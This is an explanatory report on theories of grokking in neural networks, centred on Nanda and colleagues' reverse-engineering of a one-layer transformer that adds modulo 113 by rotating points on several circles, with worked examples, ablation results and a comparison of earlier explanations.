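# Reverse-engineered modular addition and the theories of grokking

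## Grokking and the explanations offered in 2022

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorizing training data to generalizing. A neural network learns to answer every training example correctly while doing no better than chance on examples held back from training. After a long stretch of further training with little apparent change, it starts to get the held-back examples right as well. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), mostly at OpenAI, named the effect in *Grokking*. They found it in small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that were learning arithmetic with remainders.

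Grokking attracted theorists because standard accounts of learning don't explain why a network would improve after its training error is gone. *A Survey on Grokking* (2026) found 241 articles that cite the original paper and use the word "grokking" in their title or abstract. One line of that work began in August 2022, when Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum decoded the weights of a network that had grokked and found that it adds numbers by rotating points around circles. Several explanations of grokking already existed by that summer, and another, which did not rely on the decoded weights, followed in October. These explanations are a natural baseline for judging what the decoding added.

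### A small addition table

Modular addition takes two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and returns the remainder of $a+b$ on division by $p$, the modulus. With $p=5$, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2. The whole task then has 25 questions, and a table can hold all the answers. Here ten of them are missing:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
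| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |

The 15 visible entries are the training set, a fraction $r=0.6$ of all pairs. The question marks are the test set (many papers write "validation set"). A person can fill the gaps easily because they know that 3 comes after 2, but the network isn't given this order. It receives each number as a one-hot list, which is all zeros except a single 1, so the number 3 is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). In this form 3 is no closer to 4 than to 0, and the network has to learn any order among the symbols from the equations.

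For each question the network returns five scores, one per possible answer, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. Accuracy is how often the right answer has the highest score. The loss is the number that training reduces, usually minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer. The network can change a good deal while accuracy stays flat. If the probability on the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.99, for example, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.01 but accuracy doesn't change.

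Weight decay shrinks the weights during training by multiplying each one by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the step size) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. At $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, a weight that receives no other updates loses about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps.

One more tool will matter throughout. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of $p$ numbers as a sum of sine and cosine waves of whole-number frequencies. A worked line for $p=5$:

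$$(1,\ -0.81,\ 0.31,\ 0.31,\ -0.81) = \cos(2\pi\cdot 2a/5)\quad\text{for } a=0,1,2,3,4$$

The list is a single wave of frequency 2, although it looks irregular. A one-hot list, by contrast, contains every frequency in equal strength.

### The first results

Power and colleagues used $p=97$ and about a dozen operations, among them addition, division and the composition of permutations. They wrote each equation as five symbols, $a$, the operation, $b$, the equals sign and the answer, and scored the network only on the answer. Their transformer had two layers, a width of 128 and roughly 400,000 parameters outside the embeddings. (An embedding is the list of numbers that a network learns to associate with a symbol.)

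The best-known run is division modulo 97 with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, then fell. Power and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ in most of their other experiments, but they switched weight decay off for this run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Theories that attribute grokking entirely to weight decay therefore have trouble explaining this run.

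The delay depends steeply on the amount of data. For the table of products of the 120 permutations of five objects, a training share of 25–30% is near the minimum needed to generalize. In that range, each percentage point of data removed increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%, so removing five points multiplies it by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together, so grokking occurs near the smallest training set from which the network can generalize.

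On the same permutation task, the network needed less than half as much data to generalize with weight decay as it did with most of the other changes to training that Power and colleagues tried. Pulling the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero also helped, though less, and they inferred that a preference for small weights accounts for only part of the benefit. They also put up to 3,000 wrong answers in the training set, and the network still reached 100% training accuracy every time. Since a network of this size can always memorize its training data, a theory of grokking needs to explain why it generalizes.

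### Parallelograms and circles

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues at MIT (2022) explained grokking in terms of the embeddings. They used a simplified network that adds the embeddings of its two inputs, $E_a + E_b$, and passes the sum to a second network, the decoder, which outputs the answer. They started with ordinary addition, without remainders.

Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 = 14 and the test set contains 5 + 9. If the embeddings satisfy $E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so it outputs 14 for both. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of a set of embeddings as the share of all possible parallelograms that it contains. When all of them are present, the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line. For one-dimensional embeddings, the accuracy they predicted from the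 parallelograms agreed well with the measured accuracy.

They then replaced the real training process with a simpler one, an "effective theory" in the physicist's sense, in which the embeddings slide downhill on

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum |E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n|^2}{\sum_k |E_k|^2}$$

The sum in the numerator runs over pairs of training examples with equal answers, $i+j=m+n$. The denominator keeps the embeddings from collapsing to zero. Each pair gives one equation, and with enough equations the only solution is the evenly spaced line, up to shifting and stretching. For the numbers 0 to 9, the probability that a random training set contains enough pairs rises sharply around $r=0.4$. Trained networks began to form good embeddings at about the same fraction. This offers an explanation for the critical data size that Power and colleagues had observed, without requiring knowledge of what the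 decoder does. The evidence is limited to ten numbers and a network whose designers had built in the addition of embeddings by hand.

To explain the delay, Liu and colleagues mapped how training outcomes varied with the learning rates and weight decay. They sorted the outcomes by whether training and test accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps. In "comprehension", both pass less than 1,000 steps apart, and in "grokking", both pass with a longer gap. In "memorization", only training accuracy passes, and in "confusion", neither does. Grokking occurred at settings between those for comprehension and memorization, where the decoder learns too fast for the embeddings to keep up. They regarded it as a symptom of badly chosen settings. In a transformer, strong dropout (switching off random units during training) reduced the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and removed the gap. An explainer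 from Google PAIR likewise describes grokking as dependent on model size, weight decay and data size.

Both groups had seen circles. Power and colleagues took the output-layer weights of networks trained on modular addition and projected them into two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighboring points close together. In some networks the numbers formed a ring in which each step adds 8, and the structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. A single wave of frequency 12 would produce such a ring. It puts the number $a$ at the angle $2\pi\cdot 12a/97$, and since $8\times 12=96$, adding 8 moves a point by one ninety-seventh of a turn, to a neighboring position. However, Power and colleagues did not mention frequencies, and t-SNE distorts distances too much to establish that the points sit at equal angles.

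Liu and colleagues came closer in May 2022, when they trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and projected its 256-dimensional embeddings onto the two directions of greatest variation (principal component analysis). They saw no structure early in training, but the embeddings formed a circle when the network reached perfect generalization. In the simplified network with two-dimensional embeddings, they could read off the answer to $a+b$ by finding the midpoint between the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ and checking which region of the decoder's map it fell in. They add in a longer version of the paper that the first few principal components of the final embeddings carry enough information for 99% accuracy.

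These pictures showed, without any reverse-engineering of a transformer, that the numbers form a circle and that the circle accompanies generalization, but they didn't show the computation. In the simplified network, the way the two inputs combine was fixed in advance. In the transformer, Liu and colleagues did not trace how attention and the later layers turn two positions on a circle into a third. Their pictures also made the circle seem to appear about as suddenly as the jump in accuracy. The effective dimension of the embeddings rose until generalization and only then dropped, so it gave little sign that a structure was forming before then.

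### Unstable steps and random walks

Embeddings can keep improving after the training loss nears zero only if something keeps the weights moving. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) proposed that the optimizer does this as a side effect. Adam, the optimizer in most of these experiments, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients plus a small constant $\epsilon$. Once the gradients are tiny, the divisor is tiny too, and steps can become too large for the local curvature of the loss.

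Thilak and colleagues at Apple repeated the division experiment without weight decay and found a repeating cycle, the slingshot. The weights of the last layer grow quickly while the network's internal features barely change. Then the training loss spikes, the features shift rapidly and the growth levels off, after which the cycle starts again. Without explicit regularization, grokking occurred almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. For a simple quadratic loss, they showed that training is guaranteed to converge if the curvature stays below $2\epsilon/\eta$, so a larger $\epsilon$ should suppress the cycle. At $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, they indeed saw no slingshots, and the network did not generalize even after 500,000 updates.

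This is less decisive than it sounds, because a large $\epsilon$ also shortens every step that follows a tiny gradient. The network may therefore stop changing once it has fitted the training data, and would then fail to generalize whether or not slingshots matter. Thilak and colleagues also reported that weight decay gave comparable generalization much sooner, without a clear slingshot, and that they lacked "a satisfactory theoretical explanation" of the mechanism. Slingshots plausibly explain Power and colleagues' most famous run, which had no weight decay, but they can't explain grokking in general.

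Beren Millidge's blog post *Grokking Grokking* (January 2022) treats late training as a random walk driven by gradient noise. A network with far more parameters than it needs has a connected surface of weight settings with zero training loss. Training first reaches a point on this surface that most likely generalizes badly. Noise from the random choice of training examples then moves the weights along the surface until, perhaps much later, they reach a region that generalizes. Weight decay acts as a prior that good weights are close to zero, which reduces the area to search.

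Millidge presented this as speculation, and it has an obvious gap, since it doesn't explain why a random walk would stop once it had found a good region. The *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) acknowledges this and proposes that the weights drift on average toward flat regions, because noise moves them further where the loss surface curves sharply. Flat regions also take up more volume. Some evidence fits this account. Among networks trained on the permutation task, Power and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.80 between the sharpness of the solution and its test accuracy. But given enough data, they also got some generalization when they trained on the whole training set at every step with no added noise, which leaves nothing to drive a random walk.

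### Hidden progress

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested the idea of blind search directly on a different problem. In a sparse parity task, the input is a string of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$. A guess that gets all but one of the positions right correlates with the label no better than a guess that gets none, so the loss doesn't visibly improve as the guess gets closer. Networks learn the task anyway, and their error stays flat for a long time before dropping suddenly.

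If the network were searching at random, some runs would succeed early by luck, but over a million trials, none did. Runs that shared a starting point but saw different examples finished at similar times, which random search does not predict either. Widening the network should speed up a random search, as adding searchers would, but further widening soon brought no additional speedup.

Barak and colleagues found that the gradient distinguishes relevant positions from irrelevant ones from the first step, and that training amplifies the difference. For a single unit whose weights all start at 1, the gradient on the weight of a relevant position, averaged over all inputs, is one Fourier coefficient of a simple majority vote. The gradient on an irrelevant position is another, smaller coefficient. ("Fourier" here refers to products of input values, which are used for bit strings as waves are for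 remainders.) For an idealized network with $k\ge 3$, they proved that the error stays above 49% for almost all of the training time, although the weights improve throughout.

They also built what they called a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly before performance changes suddenly. They used the largest change in any one weight since the start of training, which rose steadily while the loss stayed flat. The term and the idea that a network can make progress while its loss is flat were therefore both published in July 2022, a month before anyone had decoded a modular-addition network. Both came from calculating a gradient on paper.

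The main results explain why learning can look sudden, but not why it should come long after a perfect fit. They concern training on a stream of fresh examples, where there is no fixed set to memorize and hence no gap between training and test. Barak and colleagues did observe grokking on parities when they restricted the sample and added weight decay, but they offered that as an experiment and left the theory for later. The main results are also only indirect evidence against Millidge's walk, which begins only after the network has fitted its data.

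### The size of the weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing in terms of the weight norm $w$, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. For each value of $w$, they searched for the weights with that norm that gave the lowest training loss, then recorded the training and test losses. The plot of training loss against $w$ is shaped like an L, high for small norms and near zero for all norms beyond some point. The plot of test loss is shaped like a U, with its lowest point at a norm $w_c$.

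A network that starts with a norm $w_0$ above $w_c$ falls quickly into a nearby solution that fits the training data and generalizes badly. The training gradient is then close to zero and only weight decay still acts, so the norm shrinks as $w(t)\approx w_0e^{-\lambda t}$. It reaches $w_c$ after

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\lambda}$$

In a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the delay before generalization was inversely proportional to the weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude, so halving the weight decay doubled the delay. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir later proved a general version in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. Under mild conditions and for small weight decay $\lambda$, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay, then after a time of order $1/\lambda$ starts to drift slowly toward smaller norm. The theorem covers only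 training loss and norm, so showing that the smaller weights generalize better takes a further argument.

*Omnigrok* takes its title from the idea that if large starting weights cause the delay, enlarging them should produce grokking anywhere. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark cut the MNIST set of handwritten digits from 60,000 images to 1,000, multiplied the initial weights by a constant (the initialization scale $s$), and got a delayed rise in test accuracy. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews with $s=6$ overfitted within about 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000. They also removed the effect on modular addition by holding a transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, which made training and test accuracy rise almost together.

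The theory is weakest on modular addition, the case that started the subject. Modular addition shows grokking at the standard initialization, without enlarged weights, and the norm in those runs rises during memorization before falling below its starting value. To explain this, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark let $w_c$ depend on the embeddings. With random embeddings the decoder has on the order of $p^2$ cases to sort, and with good ones only on the order of $p$, so a norm that suits memorizing is too large for generalizing. This is reasonable, but the hard part of the explanation is then how the network learns its representations. The formula also predicts an infinite delay before generalization at $\lambda=0$, but Power and colleagues' division run generalized without weight decay, and so did one of *Omnigrok*'s own experiments, on molecules. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute the molecule result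 to implicit regularization, some unidentified pressure toward smaller norm. From October 2023, other theorists instead interpreted the size of the initial weights as controlling how much a network changes its features.

*Omnigrok* also compares the rival accounts, including an informal suggestion by Rohin Shah that simple functions which generalize reach a lower loss than complicated ones which memorize, so training can still lower the loss by switching to them. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark concluded that their results support the accounts of Shah and of Barak and colleagues, as well as the parallelogram theory, and do not necessarily refute slingshots or the random walk. Since the results were compatible with every earlier theory, the available experiments were not distinguishing between them. Those experiments mostly recorded accuracy, loss and norm, which all of the theories covered.

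### What a theory can take from a decoded circuit

The decoding of August 2022 supplied a different kind of fact, a circuit, which is the part of a network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation. From here on, this report examines how theories of delayed generalization used that circuit. The parallelogram theory, the slingshot, the random walk and the parity analysis show that a theorist could make some progress without one. Later theories often cite the decoded network, but these citations can reflect four different kinds of dependence on it.

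A theory uses the algorithm as a premise if its argument fails without it. An example would be a calculation of how much weight norm the rotation method needs compared with a memorized table. A theory uses the algorithm as evidence if its argument rests on other grounds and the circuit serves as a check. For example, a circuit that grows steadily before the jump would support the claim of Barak and colleagues that models make progress while the loss stays flat. The algorithm is the thing to explain if the theory derives the waves, for instance by proving that training on an addition table must produce them. A theory may also use only the experimental set-up. The 2023 version of *Omnigrok* trains the same one-layer transformer that Nanda's team had decoded, with the same modulus of 113, and measures its norm and accuracy without using anything known about how it adds.

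## The algorithm found inside a small transformer, August 2022 to January 2023

Nanda studied the weights of one small transformer and worked out how it computes an answer from two positions on a circle, which the early pictures of circles had not shown.

### From a blog post to a paper

Nanda took up grokking while on holiday, after leaving the AI company Anthropic, where he had worked on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the algorithms inside trained networks). *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) appeared as a blog post on 15 August, with a notebook of code. Tom Lieberum did the early work. He reproduced grokking on modular subtraction and found that a simplified one-layer transformer was enough to produce it. He also noticed that the transformer's weights and activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) rise and fall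 periodically as the inputs increase. Nanda did the rest, including decoding the algorithm.

Nanda said on the podcast AXRP that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood them, then spent another week or two on refinements. He had not guessed the method beforehand. He also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the same algorithm independently, evidently by thinking about the problem.

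*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, January 2023) kept the post's algorithm and most of its evidence but changed the argument. The post had treated grokking as an example of a phase change, a sudden improvement in one capability, and Nanda suspected that such changes happen all the time in large models. The paper moved most of this speculation to an appendix and presented reverse-engineering the network as a way to build progress measures, a framing Jacob Steinhardt had suggested. Lawrence Chan and Jess Smith added tests on other networks, which Nanda had examined only loosely for the post. Nanda and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the paper at ICLR 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, which listed it as a top 25% paper.

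### The network

The network adds modulo 113. Its input has three symbols, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign. Each symbol has an embedding of 128 numbers. Four attention heads move information from $a$ and $b$ to the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the input. Each of 512 neurons then takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU function). A final set of weights turns the neurons' activations into 113 scores, one per possible answer.

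There are $113\times 113 = 12{,}769$ questions, and the training set held 30% of them, about 3,830. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay, at a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda=1$. They trained for 40,000 steps, each on the whole training set. The network soon got every training question right and generalized after about 10,000 steps. Its final test loss was $2.4\times 10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 on the right answer.

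Two facts about the trained network made it easier to decode. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention almost entirely between $a$ and $b$. Transformers also have a direct path around the neurons, but removing it here left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss to at most $9.1\times 10^{-7}$, so nearly everything relevant to the answer passes through the neurons. The network computes the scores from the neurons by weighted sums, and a single table of 113 rows and 512 columns describes that step.

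### Adding by rotation

A clock adds modulo 12. Moving the hand forward two hours from 11 gives 1, with no need to subtract 12, because the hand goes around the dial. The network does something similar with 113 positions on a circle, but it uses several circles at once and combines the two inputs by multiplication.

Let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ corresponds to a rotation by the angle $w_k a$, which takes the point $(1, 0)$ to $(\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a))$. The embedding supplies these coordinates for $a$ and for $b$. This step is easy because the network needs only 113 values of each wave, and the embedding is a lookup table that can hold any 113 values, so the network doesn't have to compute the sine of an arbitrary number.

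Next, the attention heads and neurons combine the two rotations. If $\theta_a=w_k a$ and $\theta_b=w_k b$ are the two angles, the total angle is $\theta_a+\theta_b=w_k(a+b)$, and its cosine and sine are

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

(The paper misprints the first identity, with $a$ in place of $b$ in the second cosine.) This is the difficult step because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, while most of a network's operations are additions. Taking the remainder on division by $p$ needs no separate step, since a rotation by more than a full turn ends at the same point as the rotation by the remainder.

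The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This amounts to rotating a point forward by $a$ and $b$, then back by $c$. If $c$ is the right answer, the point returns to where it started and the cosine is 1. For any other $c$, the cosine is less than 1, provided $p$ is prime. The values $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ don't depend on $a$ or $b$, so the network can store them as weights, which makes this step linear.

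Finally, the network adds up the results for its key frequencies, each with some weight $A_k$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k A_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Nanda and colleagues call this procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Later authors often call it the Clock algorithm.

For a small case, take $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, which puts 3 at the point $(-0.90,\ 0.43)$ and 5 at $(-0.22,\ -0.97)$. The identities give

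$$(-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) \approx 0.62$$

$$(0.43)(-0.22) + (-0.90)(-0.97) \approx 0.78$$

The point $(0.62,\ 0.78)$ is one seventh of the way around the circle, at the position of the number 1. Comparing it with all seven candidates, and doing the same at frequencies 2 and 3, gives these scores:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
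| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer has the highest score, 1, but 0 and 2 come close with 0.62 each. The runners-up are 4 and 5 at frequency 2, and 3 and 6 at frequency 3. Because the runners-up differ, adding the scores from all three frequencies gives the right answer a total of 3 and each wrong answer −0.5.

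### Why one frequency is not enough

With $p=113$, a single frequency works much worse. The closest wrong answers score 0.998, so the right answer leads by only about 0.0015. Accuracy would still be perfect, but the loss would be high. Reducing it to $2.4\times 10^{-7}$ requires a lead of about 16, so the network would have to multiply the single wave by roughly 10,000. Weight decay penalizes the large weights this would require.

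The network that Nanda decoded has five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At a distance of 8 from the right answer, the wave of frequency 14 nearly returns to its peak, at 0.998, but the wave of frequency 35 is at −0.990. At a distance of 16, both are high (0.994 and 0.96), but the wave of frequency 52 lowers the sum because it is at −0.65. (The paper prints −0.56, apparently with the digits swapped.) If all five waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59. Multiplying each wave by about 7 is enough to reach the network's loss.

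The algorithm does not determine which frequencies a network uses. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, since $k$ and $113-k$ give the same cosine, and each would work equally well on its own. Nanda and Lieberum found that the choice varies with the random starting weights and seems arbitrary. They listed as an unsolved problem why the network settles on five or six frequencies rather than more or fewer.

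### Waves throughout the network

The simplest evidence for the algorithm is that waves appear in every part of the network. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding and found only six strong frequencies. Five are the key frequencies. The sixth, 31, is strong in the embedding but plays no significant role later in the network, and Nanda and Lieberum did not know why. One head's attention varies at frequency 35, and the first neuron's activation varies at frequency 42. The scores, as functions of $a$ and $b$, contain just 20 substantial components, each the product of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ at the same key frequency.

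This is hard to explain as a coincidence. One-hot inputs favor no frequency, so a network that did not use waves should show about the same strength at all 56. The waves also explain the earlier pictures, since a projection onto two directions shows a circle if those directions are the cosine and sine of one frequency. In Nanda's network, the first two principal components had different frequencies, so plotting them showed no circle. Liu and colleagues looked for a circle in such a plot, a method that can therefore miss a circular representation.

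But periodic weights don't show how the network combines $a$ and $b$, because different computations can start from the same circles. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports that a team at MIT later found networks that use a different computation, the "pizza" algorithm.

### Reading the sum from the neurons

Stronger evidence comes from the table that connects the neurons to the scores. If the network uses this algorithm, the table's columns should be built from $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ at the five key frequencies, ten waves in all. Nanda and colleagues found that these ten waves reproduce the table with a remainder below 0.55% of its norm. The table therefore has a rank of approximately 10, so the scores depend almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the 512 neurons' activations.

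The algorithm also predicts the form of those ten sums. The one that goes with $\cos(w_{14}c)$, for example, should be a multiple of $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$. By the first identity, the coefficients of $\cos(w_{14}a)\cos(w_{14}b)$ and $\sin(w_{14}a)\sin(w_{14}b)$ should then be equal in size and opposite in sign. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6, and all other terms were smaller. For each of the ten sums, the predicted wave in $a+b$ accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance.

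A formula with five adjustable numbers, the weights $A_k$, also accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's roughly 1.44 million scores, 113 for each of the 12,769 questions. When the team replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the test loss fell from $2.4\times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times 10^{-8}$, so the remaining 5% was not helping the network answer unseen questions.

These results show that the network uses the waves and that waves in $a+b$ are present among the neurons. They do not explain how the neurons come to contain the products.

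### How the network multiplies

A transformer can multiply in its attention heads because each head multiplies the information from a symbol by the share of attention the symbol receives. In all four heads, the share of attention on $a$ is close to one half plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$, at a single frequency. This formula accounts for at least 97.9% of the variance in each head. If the information from $a$ or $b$ is also a wave, the result contains products of waves.

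Two heads, at frequencies 35 and 52, do this. The other two both have frequency 42, but with opposite signs, so the waves in their attention cancel. Together they pass on the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ at all five key frequencies, which makes these signals larger. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses these two heads to compensate.

The neurons multiply as well, which Nanda found very surprising, since a ReLU only cuts off negative values. Nanda and Lieberum give an approximation that shows how this can work:

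$$\text{ReLU}(0.5+\cos w_k a+\cos w_k b)\approx 0.71+0.695\,(\cos w_k a+\cos w_k b)+0.43\cos w_k a\cos w_k b$$

The neuron's input is a sum, but the neuron sets negative values to zero, which makes its output a nonlinear function that contains a product. The formula is only a rough fit for one particular input, and the researchers called the full details "highly convoluted".

Each neuron should then be a mixture of nine terms at one frequency: a constant, the cosine and sine of $w_k a$ and of $w_k b$, and the four products. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), such a mixture accounts for more than 85% of the variance in the activation. These neurons fall into groups by frequency. The group for frequency 14, for instance, has 44 neurons, which affect the scores only through $\cos(w_{14}c)$ and $\sin(w_{14}c)$.

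A single neuron doesn't compute the identity by itself. The first neuron contains the products

$$-10\cos(w_{42}a)\cos(w_{42}b) + 38\sin(w_{42}a)\sin(w_{42}b)$$

which is the same as $-24\cos(w_{42}(a+b)) + 14\cos(w_{42}(a-b))$. The second part depends on the difference of the inputs and is useless for addition. The output weights combine the neurons of a group so that such unwanted terms mostly cancel and the waves in $a+b$ add up. This is why the algorithm is much clearer in the ten weighted sums than in any one neuron.

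The account does not fully explain the other 79 neurons. Nanda and Lieberum described one group of neurons that have no particular frequency and always fire, so the ReLU has no effect on them. They were unsure what these neurons do for the network and did not establish whether they include all 79. The 85% threshold is also fairly loose, since a neuron that passes it can still have up to 15% of its variance outside the formula. Experiments that change the network can test whether these deviations matter.

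### Removing and replacing parts

An ablation removes part of a network's computation, or replaces it with something simpler, to see whether performance suffers. If the description of the algorithm is correct, removing the parts that it names should ruin performance and removing everything else should do no harm. Nanda and colleagues ran several such tests:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times 10^{-7}$ |
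| Replace the 433 fitted neurons with their formulas | $2.5\times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of the neurons | $1.2\times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | $7.2\times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only waves in $a+b$ at key frequencies in the neurons | $5.5\times 10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums of the neurons | 5.27 |

A network that guessed evenly among all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten sums made the network worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. The team used the same two operations to follow the circuit during training, measuring excluded loss with the key frequencies removed and restricted loss with only those frequencies kept.

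Several of the ablations lowered the loss, which the algorithm's correctness doesn't require. This is probably because the trained network still contains remnants of memorization, which add noise on questions outside the training set. The improvements are small in practical terms, since the network already answered with near certainty. The rise in loss to 5.27 is more important because it shows that the network has no other way of getting the answers.

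Some of these tests are weaker than they look. To remove a frequency from the scores, the team ran all 12,769 questions through the network and applied a Fourier transform to the whole set of results. The filtered score for one question therefore depends on the network's outputs for all the others, including the test questions, and part of the improvement may come from this averaging. Nanda raised the issue himself on AXRP, calling the procedure "a kind of weird thing to do and reasonable to take issue with". Keeping or removing the ten weighted sums avoids this problem because it can be done for a single question without using the outputs for the others, so those tests support the algorithm on their own.

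The test with 433 neurons left the other 79 running as before, so it shows only that the formulas are good enough for the neurons they fit. The test that kept only the ten sums does constrain the remaining neurons, since they could then affect the answer only through waves at the key frequencies. But they may still contribute to those waves in a way that nobody has described. The evidence for what the network computes is therefore stronger than the evidence for how each neuron contributes. Nanda called the network fully reverse-engineered in 2022, but acknowledged in a later review of the post that the team didn't fully understand some details.

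### From one network to others

All of these measurements come from one network at one point in training. The choice of point matters slightly because Nanda and Lieberum trained the network for 50,000 steps and saw a small further change around step 43,000, when it began to attend significantly to the equals sign. They analyzed the network as it was before that change and did not investigate what it did afterwards.

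For the paper, the team repeated the analysis on four networks that differed from the main network only in their random starting point. Each had three or four key frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies were different each time. One network used 40, 44 and 53, for example, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31. The predicted waves in $a+b$ again appeared among the neurons. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it from about $2\times 10^{-7}$ to about $6\times 10^{-8}$. The main network was therefore not an exception among networks of its kind.

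Nanda and colleagues then trained more networks with weight decay, using larger training sets, two layers instead of one, or a modulus of 53 or 109. They concluded that the 21 that generalized all use some variation of the Fourier multiplication algorithm. In 20 of them, a sum of cosines at the key frequencies accounted for between 84% and 99% of the variance in the scores. The exception, a network trained on 80% of all pairs, had only two key frequencies, and the sum accounted for 63.9% of the variance.

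The conclusion is broader than this evidence. For these networks, the team measured how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies and how well waves in $a+b$ fit the neurons and the scores. They did not trace the multiplication through each network's attention heads and neurons as they had for the main one. Networks that fit well have the right waves but could produce them in different ways, and "some variation" could cover considerable differences.

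Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay fit the description less well. Their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It was between 0.19 and 0.26 for the dropout networks, against 0.55 to 0.80 for the 21 networks with weight decay. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the cosines accounted for only 71–74% of the variance in the scores. These networks still answered about 99.6% of test questions correctly, so a network can learn modular addition without the sparse set of frequencies that made the first network readable. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the dropout networks needed more training, and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of its computation.

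A network without attention heads was closer to the $p=7$ example. Nanda and Lieberum trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden neurons on addition modulo 113 and found that it learned the same algorithm, using only its neurons to multiply. It had a group of three to seven neurons for each of the 56 frequencies. The algorithm therefore does not require a network to concentrate on a handful of frequencies, and a theory that derives the waves has to treat their number as a separate question.

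The decoding also covers only the network's general solution. Nanda and Lieberum did not work out how the same network memorizes its training set before it generalizes, and they listed this among the project's open questions. They assumed that memorizing happens sooner because it takes less coordination between parts of the network, but they had no decoded circuit to support this. A theory that explains grokking by comparing the two solutions can use this work's detailed description of the general one, but needs another source for the memorizing one.

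## Progress measures and the three phases of training, January 2023

The ablations show what the finished network depends on. Nanda and colleagues applied two of them throughout training to find out when that dependence developed. Like Barak and colleagues, they wanted progress measures, but they derived theirs from the decoded circuit instead of a gradient. They also defined a progress measure as one that must be causally connected to the jump in performance.

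### From ablations to measurements

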